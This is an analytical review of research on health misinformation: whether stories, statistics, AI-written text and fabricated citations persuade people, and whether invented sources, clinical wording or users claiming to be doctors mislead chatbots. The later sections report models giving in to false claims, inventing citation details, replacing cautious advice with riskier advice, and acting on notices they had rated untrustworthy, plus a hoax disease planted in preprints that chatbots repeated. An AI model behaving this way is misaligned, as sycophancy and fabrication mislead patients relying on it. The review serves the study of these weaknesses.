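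Knowing where the stories came from protected people only partly. In another experiment, 265 people saw a statistic of 20% and then read 20 posts from either an antivaccination website or a neutral health forum. Those who thought the posts came from the antivaccination site perceived less risk overall. But perceived risk still rose with the share of bad reports, and the source did not detectably weaken that effect.

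### What the wider research shows

Outside these experiments, stories are not generally more persuasive than statistics. In a meta-analysis of 65 direct comparisons with 13,113 participants, the difference in persuasiveness was r = 0.016 (95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.045). This is a d of about 0.03, and the upper end of the interval is about 0.09. Stories did have an advantage in health messages that recommended ways to prevent illness.

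Which persuades more depends on the outcome measured. A meta-analysis of health campaigns, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. The researchers suggest that statistics affect beliefs more because both involve reasoning, and that stories affect intentions more because both involve feelings.

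Research on other topics has found partly similar results. In *What works best* (2008), men who have sex with men felt most at risk of hepatitis B, and had the strongest intention to get vaccinated, after reading a personal account. In *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), Choi, Chen and Guo also found that stories raised perceived risk and intentions, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on circumstances.

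If false testimonials work the same way, their advantage over false statistics would be in changing intentions. But misinformation usually has little effect on intentions, so a false testimonial could change more people's plans than a false statistic would and still change few.

Whether stories persuade more than statistics may also depend on the topic. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) analysed 61 papers and concluded that anecdotes are more persuasive than statistics when people are emotionally engaged, such as when the issue concerns health, involves a severe threat or affects them personally. They found that statistics are more persuasive when engagement is low. A parent reading about a child's dangerous reaction to a vaccine would be highly engaged, so this result suggests that a false testimonial about such a reaction would be effective.

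The analysis of 65 comparisons only partly fits this, because it found no overall advantage for stories on health topics. Both meta-analyses compared studies that differed in many ways, so neither can show that emotional engagement caused the difference. An experiment could test this by giving the same story and statistic to people with more or less at stake.

### Compared with what?

Some of the larger estimates of storytelling's effect come from comparing people who received a story with people who received no message. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found that exposure to a story had correlations of 0.17 with beliefs and 0.19 with attitudes (d of about 0.35 and 0.39). These figures include the effect of the information in the stories, which plain text might have conveyed just as well.

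In *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) found that stories in film, television and radio shifted beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations and intentions by 0.30, compared with no message or an unrelated one. In 14 comparisons with non-narrative messages that had equivalent content, the stories were slightly more persuasive, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the content, although 14 comparisons are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the story form.

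Rahmani and colleagues suggest that stories may have an advantage mainly because people choose to read or watch them. Experiments usually can't detect this because they give every participant a message and ask them to pay attention to it. On social media, a false testimonial might reach more people than a false statistic, even if readers found both equally convincing.

The evidence that stories persuade is weaker for written stories than for audio and video. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 9,330 participants, found a small overall effect (r = 0.063, or a d of about 0.13). The effect was significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. Results from television drama may therefore not apply to written testimonials, though the forum posts about dysomeria, which were also text, clearly affected perceived risk.

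Two experiments that used stories to fight misinformation got different results. In *Using narratives to correct politically charged health misinformation*, belief in a falsehood averaged 5.60 without a correction, 4.86 after a factual correction and 4.02 after one told as a story. The story lowered belief by about 0.47 standard deviations more than the facts did. *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance* used videos to prepare people for vaccine misinformation and found that the format made no difference. Willingness to get vaccinated averaged 3.05 whether the video used a story, facts or both, compared with 2.77 in the control group.

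### Why a story might persuade

The usual explanation is that readers become absorbed in a story, which psychologists call narrative transportation. They concentrate on the events, picture them and share the characters' feelings. Absorbed readers are supposed to counterargue less, meaning that they think of fewer objections. According to the reasoning Rahmani and colleagues describe, people argue back when they know that someone is trying to persuade them, and they become less aware of this while following a plot.

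*What works best* proposes a related explanation for its hepatitis B result. A statistic about people like the reader may threaten how they see themselves, so they look for reasons to dismiss it. A personal account may provoke less defensiveness.

Stories may also persuade because vivid cases are easy to remember. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. If a story about a seizure after a vaccination is the first thing a parent remembers, seizures may seem more common than they are.

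Ease of remembering influences judgements in general. In many experiments, researchers ask people to think of either a few examples, which is easy, or many, which is hard, and then compare their judgements. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled 582 results from such research and found a medium-sized effect. The feeling of ease accounted for about a third to a half of it. Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often, may have inflated the effect by up to a third.

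A direct test with vaccine stories found no support for this explanation. The Communication Initiative's *Facts Tell, Stories Sell?* summarises two experiments by Vandeberg and colleagues, who wrote texts for and against childhood vaccination. Each text was either a factual article or a story about a mother weighing up the decision. All of them mentioned 12 symptoms of measles and 12 side effects of vaccines, so both formats gave readers the same number of examples. Among 418 British and American participants, the stories did not make examples easier to recall or increase the perceived risk.

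The same experiment tentatively suggested that the antivaccine story reduced readers' resistance and made their attitudes to vaccination less favourable. When Vandeberg and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 403 people, the format did not predict either outcome, but people's hesitancy about vaccines before reading predicted both.

These results look very different from those of Betsch and colleagues, probably because measles vaccination is familiar and dysomeria is not. Scientific references also seem to influence readers most when a claim is unfamiliar. The number of stories differed too. Readers can treat 20 forum posts as a small survey and estimate how often side effects occur, which is hard to do from one mother's account.

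That last explanation doesn't depend on absorption or vivid memories. Betsch and colleagues cite experiments in which stories influenced people even when they contained no emotion and only stated that the side effect had occurred. They argue that people judge how likely an event is from the sample of cases they read. If so, even dull fake testimonials could mislead people by distorting the apparent rate of side effects.

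### Stories written by machines

Chatbots can write fake testimonials quickly, but machine-written stories have not generally been more absorbing than human ones. In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) took stories from published persuasion research and had ChatGPT write its own versions from descriptions of them. Over 2,000 people took part in three preregistered experiments, and some saw a false label saying who had written the story.

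ChatGPT's stories were often as persuasive as the human ones and generally provoked less counterarguing. But readers tended to find the human stories more absorbing, according to the researchers' own account in Stuff, *Your favorite story won't be written by AI* (2024). This is odd if absorption prevents counterarguing. Perhaps ChatGPT's stories were bland enough to give readers little to object to, but the experiments did not establish that.

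People found a story less absorbing and less persuasive, and argued against it more, when they were told that AI had written it, according to the abstract reproduced by Neuroscience News. This result is weak evidence about how persuasive a fake testimonial would be, because its author would want readers to believe that a patient wrote it.

In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) compared a much wider range of stories. They gave 100 German students and ChatGPT the same 100 topics, such as "a creative saleswoman", and asked for an entertaining story of up to 400 words. Then 380 other people each read one of the 200 stories without knowing who had written it. Readers found ChatGPT's stories less absorbing than the students', but no less novel or entertaining.

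The researchers attribute the difference to ChatGPT's use of fewer personal pronouns, which help readers follow a character's perspective. This weakness may matter less in a patient's testimonial, since first-person accounts naturally use "I" and "my" often. The study is also a poor guide to current chatbots because it used GPT-3.5 in September 2023, and newer models are far more capable.

An emotional reaction to a message is not enough to show that it persuaded the reader. In a more recent preregistered experiment, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read personalised, AI-written letters about climate change, presented as if from the future. The letters increased parents' empathic concern but did not change their uncertainty about climate change or their sense of personal connection to it, and had no consistent effect on their behaviour. Each parent read the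 material only once, so repeated exposure might have a larger effect.

None of these experiments compared a machine-written testimonial with a statistic supporting the same false health claim. The evidence on human-written stories probably applies to similar machine-written ones if readers assume that a patient wrote them, because they would have no reason to read them differently. Evidence on accurate stories applies less well to false ones. *Exploring the Use of Storytelling in Vaccination*, a 2026 review, found 50 studies that reported a change after people encountered a story about vaccination. The change was positive in 42, and the eight negative results came from material such as misinformation and stories about side effects.

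### When readers learn that a story is invented

A story can be less persuasive when readers know it is a fake. In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, Appel and Malečkar presented a story as fact, as fiction or as a fake, meaning fiction that someone had passed off as true. The story was less engaging and less influential when labelled a fake than when labelled fiction, according to a summary by OnFiction (2013). It was presented as untrue in both cases, so readers seem to have been reacting to the deception.

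Learning afterwards that a story was false may help less. Green and Donahue (2011) found that a supposedly factual story's effect on readers' beliefs persisted after they learned it was false. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, readers may want to correct their beliefs but be unable to. Someone who has absorbed several ideas from a patient's story may not remember where they came from.

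Learning that a machine wrote a story can also upset people, even when the story is based on real experiences. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), participants read AI-written stories that drew on comments from community members. Several participants in the online experiment reacted with aversion when they learned that AI had written the stories. People from the community, who knew about the project and its human oversight, mostly accepted them. These reactions don't show whether learning about the AI's role changed anyone's mind, and the stories were not health falsehoods.

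It is unclear how long the influence of a false story lasts. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, found that information in a fictional story changed readers' beliefs about the real world, and that the effect grew after they finished reading. But Rahmani and colleagues found that the effects of films, television and radio were about as large after a delay as immediately afterwards. An experiment that measures belief only immediately after a testimonial could therefore underestimate its influence, and would not show whether the belief persists after readers forget its source.

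## Is machine-written health text more persuasive than human-written text?

Readers often find machine-written health text clearer than human-written text and at least as trustworthy, but there is little evidence that it changes more minds. Most direct comparisons used ordinary medical answers or corrections of myths, not deliberate falsehoods. No published experiment seems to have added fabricated citations, experts or testimonials one at a time to a false health article written by a language model. For now, research on human-written falsehoods is the best guide to how each feature affects persuasiveness.

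### The missing experiment

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* notes that few studies have examined how AI-generated misinformation affects people's thinking. In *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, Malkoç (2026) proposes an experiment that would partly fill this gap. Malkoç's untested hypothesis is that people will believe a false claim more, and be more likely to act on it, when it uses clinical terminology instead of everyday language. Malkoç's definition of clinical language also includes fabricated references, so a test that added all these features at once would not show whether the references or the vocabulary mattered.

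Malkoç cites as supporting evidence a randomised trial with 111 medical students, which Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients. One group had no AI help, another saw correct AI explanations, and a third saw AI explanations that sounded authoritative but were wrong. The wrong explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with no help, while the correct ones did not significantly raise it.

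The trial shows that false AI explanations can mislead people with some medical training. But no group saw the same wrong explanations in everyday language, so the trial can't show that clinical wording misled the students. It also had no human-written explanations for comparison. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 37 students, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more, so the trial could have missed a smaller benefit from correct explanations.

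### Early comparisons with GPT-3

In 2023, Spitale and colleagues published a preregistered study comparing health tweets written by people with those written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, the 697 participants rated GPT-3's false tweets as true more often than false tweets by people, and struggled to tell which tweets were machine-written. The result is now mostly of historical interest because models have become much better since GPT-3, and a tweet has little room for references or a patient's story.

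*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) also used GPT-3. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had the model write its own answers. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers, and the researchers sorted these answers into "high accuracy" and "low accuracy". In the first of three experiments, each with about 100 people, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer and were right about half the time.

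The second experiment, with 96 people in the analysis, is the most useful here because nobody told the participants who had written the answers.

| Rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
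| Completeness (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The high-accuracy AI answers did significantly better than the doctors' answers on every measure except willingness to follow the advice. The low-accuracy AI answers did so only on ease of understanding. Shekar and colleagues describe low-accuracy answers as "more trustworthy" in one heading, but the difference from the doctors' answers (d ≈ 0.19) could easily be due to chance.

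An answer also counted as "low accuracy" if one physician called it accurate and the other three called it "maybe" accurate, so the label didn't necessarily mean false. The physicians who sorted the answers apparently knew that a machine had written them, which may have made them harsher. When other physicians rated the AI and HealthTap answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The public's similar ratings are therefore less alarming than the paper's title suggests.

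The human-written answers were also a weak comparison. The HealthTap answers were short and sometimes sloppy. One that the paper reprints, about taping an athlete's fingers, has several typing errors. A carefully edited article by a doctor might do much better.

### Fact-checks and corrections

Professional fact-checkers are harder for language models to outperform. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts* (2025), Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues collected 1,498 human-written fact-checks of COVID-19 claims and had three language models check the same claims. Ninety-nine Americans then each compared five pairs of articles, without knowing that AI had written any of them. To keep the lengths similar, the researchers used only human articles of 250 to 350 words.

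Readers found the AI article more persuasive in 62% of the 495 comparisons and the human one in 29%. The results for clarity and for including the necessary information were almost identical. Yet the AI articles scored lower on software measures of evidence, forceful language and expressions of certainty.

This seems to suggest that readers don't need much evidence to find an article persuasive. But the software scored the full collection, in which human articles averaged 765 words and AI articles 335, so the shorter human articles that people read may have had less evidence than the average human article. Readers also only compared two articles side by side, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's belief in the COVID-19 claims changed.

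Readers were more likely to prefer the AI-written article when it used fewer authority-related expressions than the human-written one. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on how persuasive authoritative sources are. But their software appears to have measured respect for authority as a moral value, so the result is probably weak evidence about the effect of quoting a doctor or a health agency.

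Ji and Zhang (2026), in *Can artificial intelligence debunk health misinformation more effectively than humans?*, compared AI and human corrections in three studies. The AI corrections were stronger on emotional appeal and logical argument but weaker on the credibility of the speaker, and all three qualities contributed to how persuasive the corrections seemed. The first two results may still be compatible with the low scores that software gave AI fact-checks for evidence and forceful language, because the two teams used different texts and an argument can seem logical to a reader without containing much evidence.

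Fabricated experts and citations are meant to make a speaker seem credible, so they might matter more in machine-written text, which was weaker in credibility, than in human-written text. But the corrections were true, and nobody has tested this with falsehoods.

### Explanations for false headlines

An experiment on news and trivia comes closest to testing the effect of adding one feature to a machine-written falsehood. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 people each rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). About half the people rated news headlines, and the rest rated trivia. After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could change their answer. Some people saw only a verdict, such as "This is true", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.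 Roughly half of the feedback was wrong.

Wrong feedback lowered belief in true headlines more than it raised belief in false ones. A wrong verdict alone lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. For false headlines, the verdict raised belief by 0.71 points and the explanation added 0.32.

The regression behind the 0.32 seems to compare wrong feedback with correct feedback, not with no feedback. If so, part of the 0.32 could come from correct explanations making people more sceptical of false headlines, rather than wrong explanations making them more credulous. The analysis also treated 20 ratings from the same person as independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

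Danry and colleagues also report that wrong AI explanations changed people's ratings more than correct ones did. They did not preregister this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect how far people's ratings could still change. Someone who already thinks a false headline is false can't change their rating much after reading an explanation of why it is false.

Wrong explanations were less persuasive when they were also logically invalid, meaning that they wouldn't have justified the verdict even if they were true. For example, someone might argue that vitamin Q must cure hiccups because many pharmacies sell it. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after wrong explanations of this kind than after logically valid ones.

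People who scored well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not detectably better protected. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a wrong explanation. This resembles Kuru and Zhang's provisional finding that people confident with numbers responded more to invented vaccine statistics.

The experiment shows that giving a reason can make a false verdict more persuasive, but it included no human-written explanations and most of the material was not about health. Participants also knew that the feedback came from an AI, whereas someone publishing a fake health article would probably hide its use.

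### Clarity and detail

*Generative AI and health misinformation*, a 2026 paper that proposes a framework for the subject, suggests that AI-generated falsehoods might persuade because they are fluent, sound expert, and link facts into a causal story that is easy to remember. These features usually occur together, so comparing whole texts can't separate their effects.

Clarity is the best-supported explanation in the health studies. In Shekar and colleagues' blind experiment, the low-accuracy AI answers scored about 0.48 standard deviations higher than the doctors' answers on ease of understanding, and 0.19 higher on trustworthiness. The AI answers were no longer than the doctors' (40 to 44 words on average, against 47), so length can't explain the difference.

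The AI texts seem to be clear for reasons other than short words and sentences. On standard readability formulas, which are based on word and sentence length, the AI answers did not differ significantly from the doctors', and the AI fact-checks scored as harder to read than the human ones. Readers of the fact-checks said they liked the AI articles' focus, neutral tone, professional appearance and accessible language, so good organisation may matter more than simple vocabulary.

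Even so, neither team tested clarity directly, and people who trust an answer may be more inclined to call it clear. A proper test would be to rewrite the human text to be as well organised as the AI text, without changing its claims, and see whether the difference disappears.

Machine-written text may also be more persuasive because it is more detailed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a study in which AI-generated misinformation tended to add details, express uncertainty and imitate a personal tone. This finding doesn't show which, if any, of these habits persuades readers. Many details, such as the place and date of a supposed discovery, are also factual claims, so it is hard to separate the effect of detail from that of the number of claims.

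### The number of claims

The best evidence on how the number of claims affects persuasion comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values.

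Providing facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was just trying to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations could also have helped.

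Focusing on information often made the models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it focused on information, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. But the inaccuracy itself did not seem to persuade people, since conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims.

In one condition, the researchers told a model to use made-up information. Persuasion did not rise, and the estimated effect was slightly negative (−0.73 points, p = 0.157). But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the model barely followed the instruction. We can therefore infer very little from this result about how persuasive a text full of invented evidence would be.

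A later project compared AI with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, even after the debaters had practised against it. In some conversations, the researchers then limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as a debater's.

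| Persuader | Words per message | Factual claims per conversation | Points behind unrestricted AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | about 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | about 37 | n/a |

The debaters' claim counts are inferred from the reported increase after coaching (1.6 claims, or 54%). Once restricted, AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). It therefore seems unlikely that AI's wording is more persuasive regardless of length. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

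But the number of claims isn't the whole explanation, because restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. The restriction also changed more than the number of claims, since shorter and slower messages give readers more time to think of objections. Coaching led debaters to make more claims without detectably improving their results, but this is weak evidence against the theory. At 0.3 points per claim, 1.6 more claims would add only about half a point, which the experiment was too small to detect.

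Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim could persuade a little, a longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader, or people could treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The last is the "length equals strength" rule of thumb from the heuristic-systematic model.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People were also hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the claims was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). These findings are the most relevant to fabricated citations because they suggest that an invented fact is about as persuasive as a real one to someone who doesn't check it.

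### From politics to health

People probably can't spot invented medical facts any more easily than invented political ones, so that part of the political evidence should apply to health too. A fabricated citation also adds several factual-sounding claims, such as a trial's year, number of patients and result. Some of its effect may come from these claims rather than from the apparent authority of a study. An experiment on citations should therefore match the versions on number of claims as well as length. The number of claims could also help explain why longer health falsehoods had larger effects in Schmid and Bauer's analysis.

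The size of the political effects is less likely to carry over to false health articles. Those effects come mostly from conversations, and an article can't respond to a reader's objections. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word AI-written message, which implies that the message alone shifted opinion by about 7 points. Participants also gave opinions on policies rather than judging whether a medical claim was true.

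The number of claims also doesn't explain the health comparisons very well. GPT-3's medical answers were no longer than the doctors', and the AI fact-checks that readers preferred were about as long as the human ones. Clarity explains the results for those short texts better. The number of claims probably matters more in long articles and conversations with chatbots. Extra citations may not have the same effect as extra claims, since five citations under a chatbot's answer raised trust no more than one did.

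The political effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. A single false health article would probably have an even smaller effect after that long, unless readers kept seeing the claim elsewhere.

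## Do fabricated sources also mislead the AI systems people ask for health advice?

Fabricated sources can mislead chatbots as well as people. In tests, models accepted more false medical claims when the text looked like a hospital record, and gave in more often to users who claimed to be doctors. Invented citations had mixed effects, and some models rejected more false claims when a citation was attached.

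A health falsehood can also reach the public through a chatbot. Someone publishes a false claim backed by an invented study, and a chatbot is trained on the page or finds it through a web search. The chatbot then repeats the claim in its own words to a person who never sees the original and so can't notice that the journal doesn't exist. Models also invent references themselves, as Topaz and colleagues measured, but here the fabrication comes from the published page.

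### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented "bixonimania", a condition in which screens supposedly cause sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed). By April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "intriguing" and "relatively rare", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched.

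Anyone who read the bixonimania preprints should have spotted the hoax, but people who heard about the disease from a chatbot saw none of the clues. In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the methods section admitted that the paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. A peer-reviewed paper cited the disease as real anyway.

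The hoax shows that fake preprints can get into chatbots' health answers, but not how often this happens. Some of the questions used the invented name, and a search for that name could have found little except the fakes. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled out the alternatives. She emphasises training data, but chatbots that used the name within months may have found it by searching the web. The hoax also had no version without preprints, so it can't show whether the scientific format made a difference.

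### Hospital notes and social media myths

Omar, Sorin and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. They used three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes to which physicians had added one false recommendation, 140 health myths from online forums, and simulated cases that physicians had checked. The models had to say whether each text contained anything medically wrong, and a model accepted a falsehood if it failed to flag it.

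Accounts of the study disagree about its size. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reproduces a commentary from *The Lancet*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. The accounts agree more closely on the results. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that models accepted roughly 32% of the fabricated content overall. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives rates of 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for myths from the forum site Reddit.

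The notes and the Reddit posts differed in their claims as well as their style, so clinical language may not explain the whole gap between 46% and 9%. Science-Based Medicine attributes the gap to clinical language and wrongly describes the two sets as the same false claims in different styles. The notes contained new inventions, such as advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet, while the Reddit posts contained rumours already in circulation. A model's training data probably includes many pages debunking a popular myth and none debunking a sentence that a physician made up for the study. Some of the gap may therefore come from familiarity, and only an experiment that puts the same claims into both styles could show how much.

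The researchers did vary one credibility cue while keeping the claims the same. Adding a senior doctor's endorsement raised acceptance slightly, from 32% to 35%, according to Science-Based Medicine. It made no material difference to acceptance of the social media myths. Arguing that many people supported the claim had a much larger effect, lowering acceptance to about one in eight.

These rates may underestimate those in ordinary use, because the prompts told the models to look for errors. A chatbot summarising a patient's notes usually has no such instruction. But requiring a yes-or-no answer may have raised the rates, because the models couldn't express doubt.

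### Invented citations

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested invented sources more directly. They studied medical sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim instead of giving the correct answer. They put 500 medical questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The user made a false claim with no source, with one invented article, or with an appeal to expert consensus and invented guidelines. The claim came either in the user's first message or after the model had already answered correctly.

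| When the user made the false claim | No source | One invented article | Invented guidelines and consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the first message | 1.99% | 2.53% | 3.08% |
| After a correct answer | 8.69% | 6.63% | 5.67% |

The percentages show how often the models accepted the false claim. Invented sources made this more common when they appeared in the first message, but less common when they were introduced after the model had answered. The last column differs in both the kind and number of sources, so it doesn't show whether several citations work better or worse than one.

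The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B-Thinking accepted fewer than 1% of first-message claims whatever the evidence, and invented sources did not clearly raise their rates. The increase came from Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B. In the bottom row, where the average fell, one invented article raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 7.9% to 12.6%.

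Ping and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reasoning that two of the models wrote before answering. When the user cited invented sources, the models spent 24% of their sentences assessing the user's claim and evidence if they had already answered the medical question, compared with 18% if they had not. Having already answered may let a model examine the citation more closely. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is only a possible explanation. In one first-message trial, Qwen3-235B-Thinking missed a fake citation and then invented an author and a study method for it.

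The low rates could be falsely reassuring. In half of the trials, the model's instructions contained the correct answer, which most members of the public would not supply. The rate was also much higher for questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk, at 16.6% across all conditions and 13.7% even when the instructions contained the correct answer.

In another experiment, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) combined true and false claims from medicine, law, science and general knowledge with real and fabricated citations. Fabricated citations raised error rates on true claims for all seven models, including by 15 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT 5.4 mini and 3 for DeepSeek V3.2. On false claims, they reduced errors for Claude, GPT and Llama 3.1 8B, but raised them by up to about 5 points for Phi-4 Mini and the Gemma models.

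The results for Claude, GPT and Llama are hard to reconcile with Khurana and colleagues' view that the errors on true claims are a response to the citation's authority. If these models deferred to citations, they should have accepted more claims, both true and false, when a citation was attached. Instead, they seem to have become more likely to reject claims that came with a citation. This would block some falsehoods, but it would also lead the models to deny some true medical facts.

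The models probably weren't detecting fakes, because real citations also raised errors on true claims for six of the seven models. Many of the real citations matched the claim poorly, and about half came from a different subject, so they would often count as fabricated by the definition used here. The effects were largest for general knowledge, so the averages may overstate the effects in medicine.

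### Users who say they are doctors

Claiming medical expertise had a more consistent effect than citing a source. In the experiment by Ping and colleagues, models abandoned correct answers after 5.1% of challenges from laypeople and 9.0% of challenges from users who said they were physicians. The rate was 8.2% for supposed medical students but 5.8% for supposed nurses, so clinical experience alone does not explain the differences.

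Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, gave eight models medical exam questions and added that other physicians had ruled out the right answer. The prompts described these physicians as either experienced or inexperienced, and worded their opinion either firmly or tentatively. Models made more mistakes when the physicians were experienced. Firm wording had an even larger effect, although a writer can word a false claim as firmly as a true one.

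GPT-4o was the most easily influenced model in this study, but according to several accounts of Omar's work, it had the lowest acceptance rate (10.6%) among the models that gave usable answers. However, Omar and colleagues asked models to look for an error, while Lim and colleagues measured how much a wrong opinion reduced accuracy on exam questions. Accuracy can also fall further in a model that starts with a high score. GPT-4o may be good at finding falsehoods when asked to and still give too much weight to a doctor's opinion when asked for a diagnosis.

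### Changes in advice

Fabricated evidence can also change what a model recommends. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, asked models to rate false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without invented support such as expert statements, anecdotal reports and supposed leaks. The invented support raised ratings by 93% on average. The table gives some of the health results.

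| Model | Obvious falsehood, no evidence | Obvious falsehood, fabricated evidence | Subtle falsehood, no evidence | Subtle falsehood, fabricated evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.07 | 2.34 | 1.67 | 3.21 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.17 | 2.77 | 1.97 | 3.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.10 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.45 | 2.87 | 2.35 | 3.63 |

The 93% sounds more dramatic than the ratings themselves because they started near the bottom of the scale. With fabricated evidence, GPT-5's average rating for subtle health falsehoods was just above the midpoint, closer to undecided than convinced. Human experts also found the evidence credible, rating it 3.79 out of 5 on average. It isn't unreasonable to become less sure of something after reading plausible evidence one can't check.

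More worryingly, in 29% of cases the fabricated evidence led the AI systems to replace a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, with a riskier one, such as acting immediately. The claims covered eight subjects, including sport and technology, so the rate for medical advice could differ. Wan and colleagues also combined several kinds of support, so their results can't show whether the experts, the anecdotes or the leaks caused the riskier advice.

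A model's stated opinion is a poor guide to what it will do. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedules, along with a user's request to act on them. When a model had just rated a notice untrustworthy, it still carried out the harmful request 27% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. These were not health tasks, but a medical assistant that books appointments or orders supplements could have the same weakness.

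Kanaan and colleagues also found that harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average when models were not asked for a rating. Omar and Wan both asked models to judge a claim, so their tests may underestimate how often a chatbot would pass on the same falsehood in an ordinary conversation.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer and larger models tend to start with fewer errors, but fabricated support still influences them. In Omar's test, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted over 45% of the falsehoods on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted under 25%. Models with extra medical training generally did worse than general-purpose ones.

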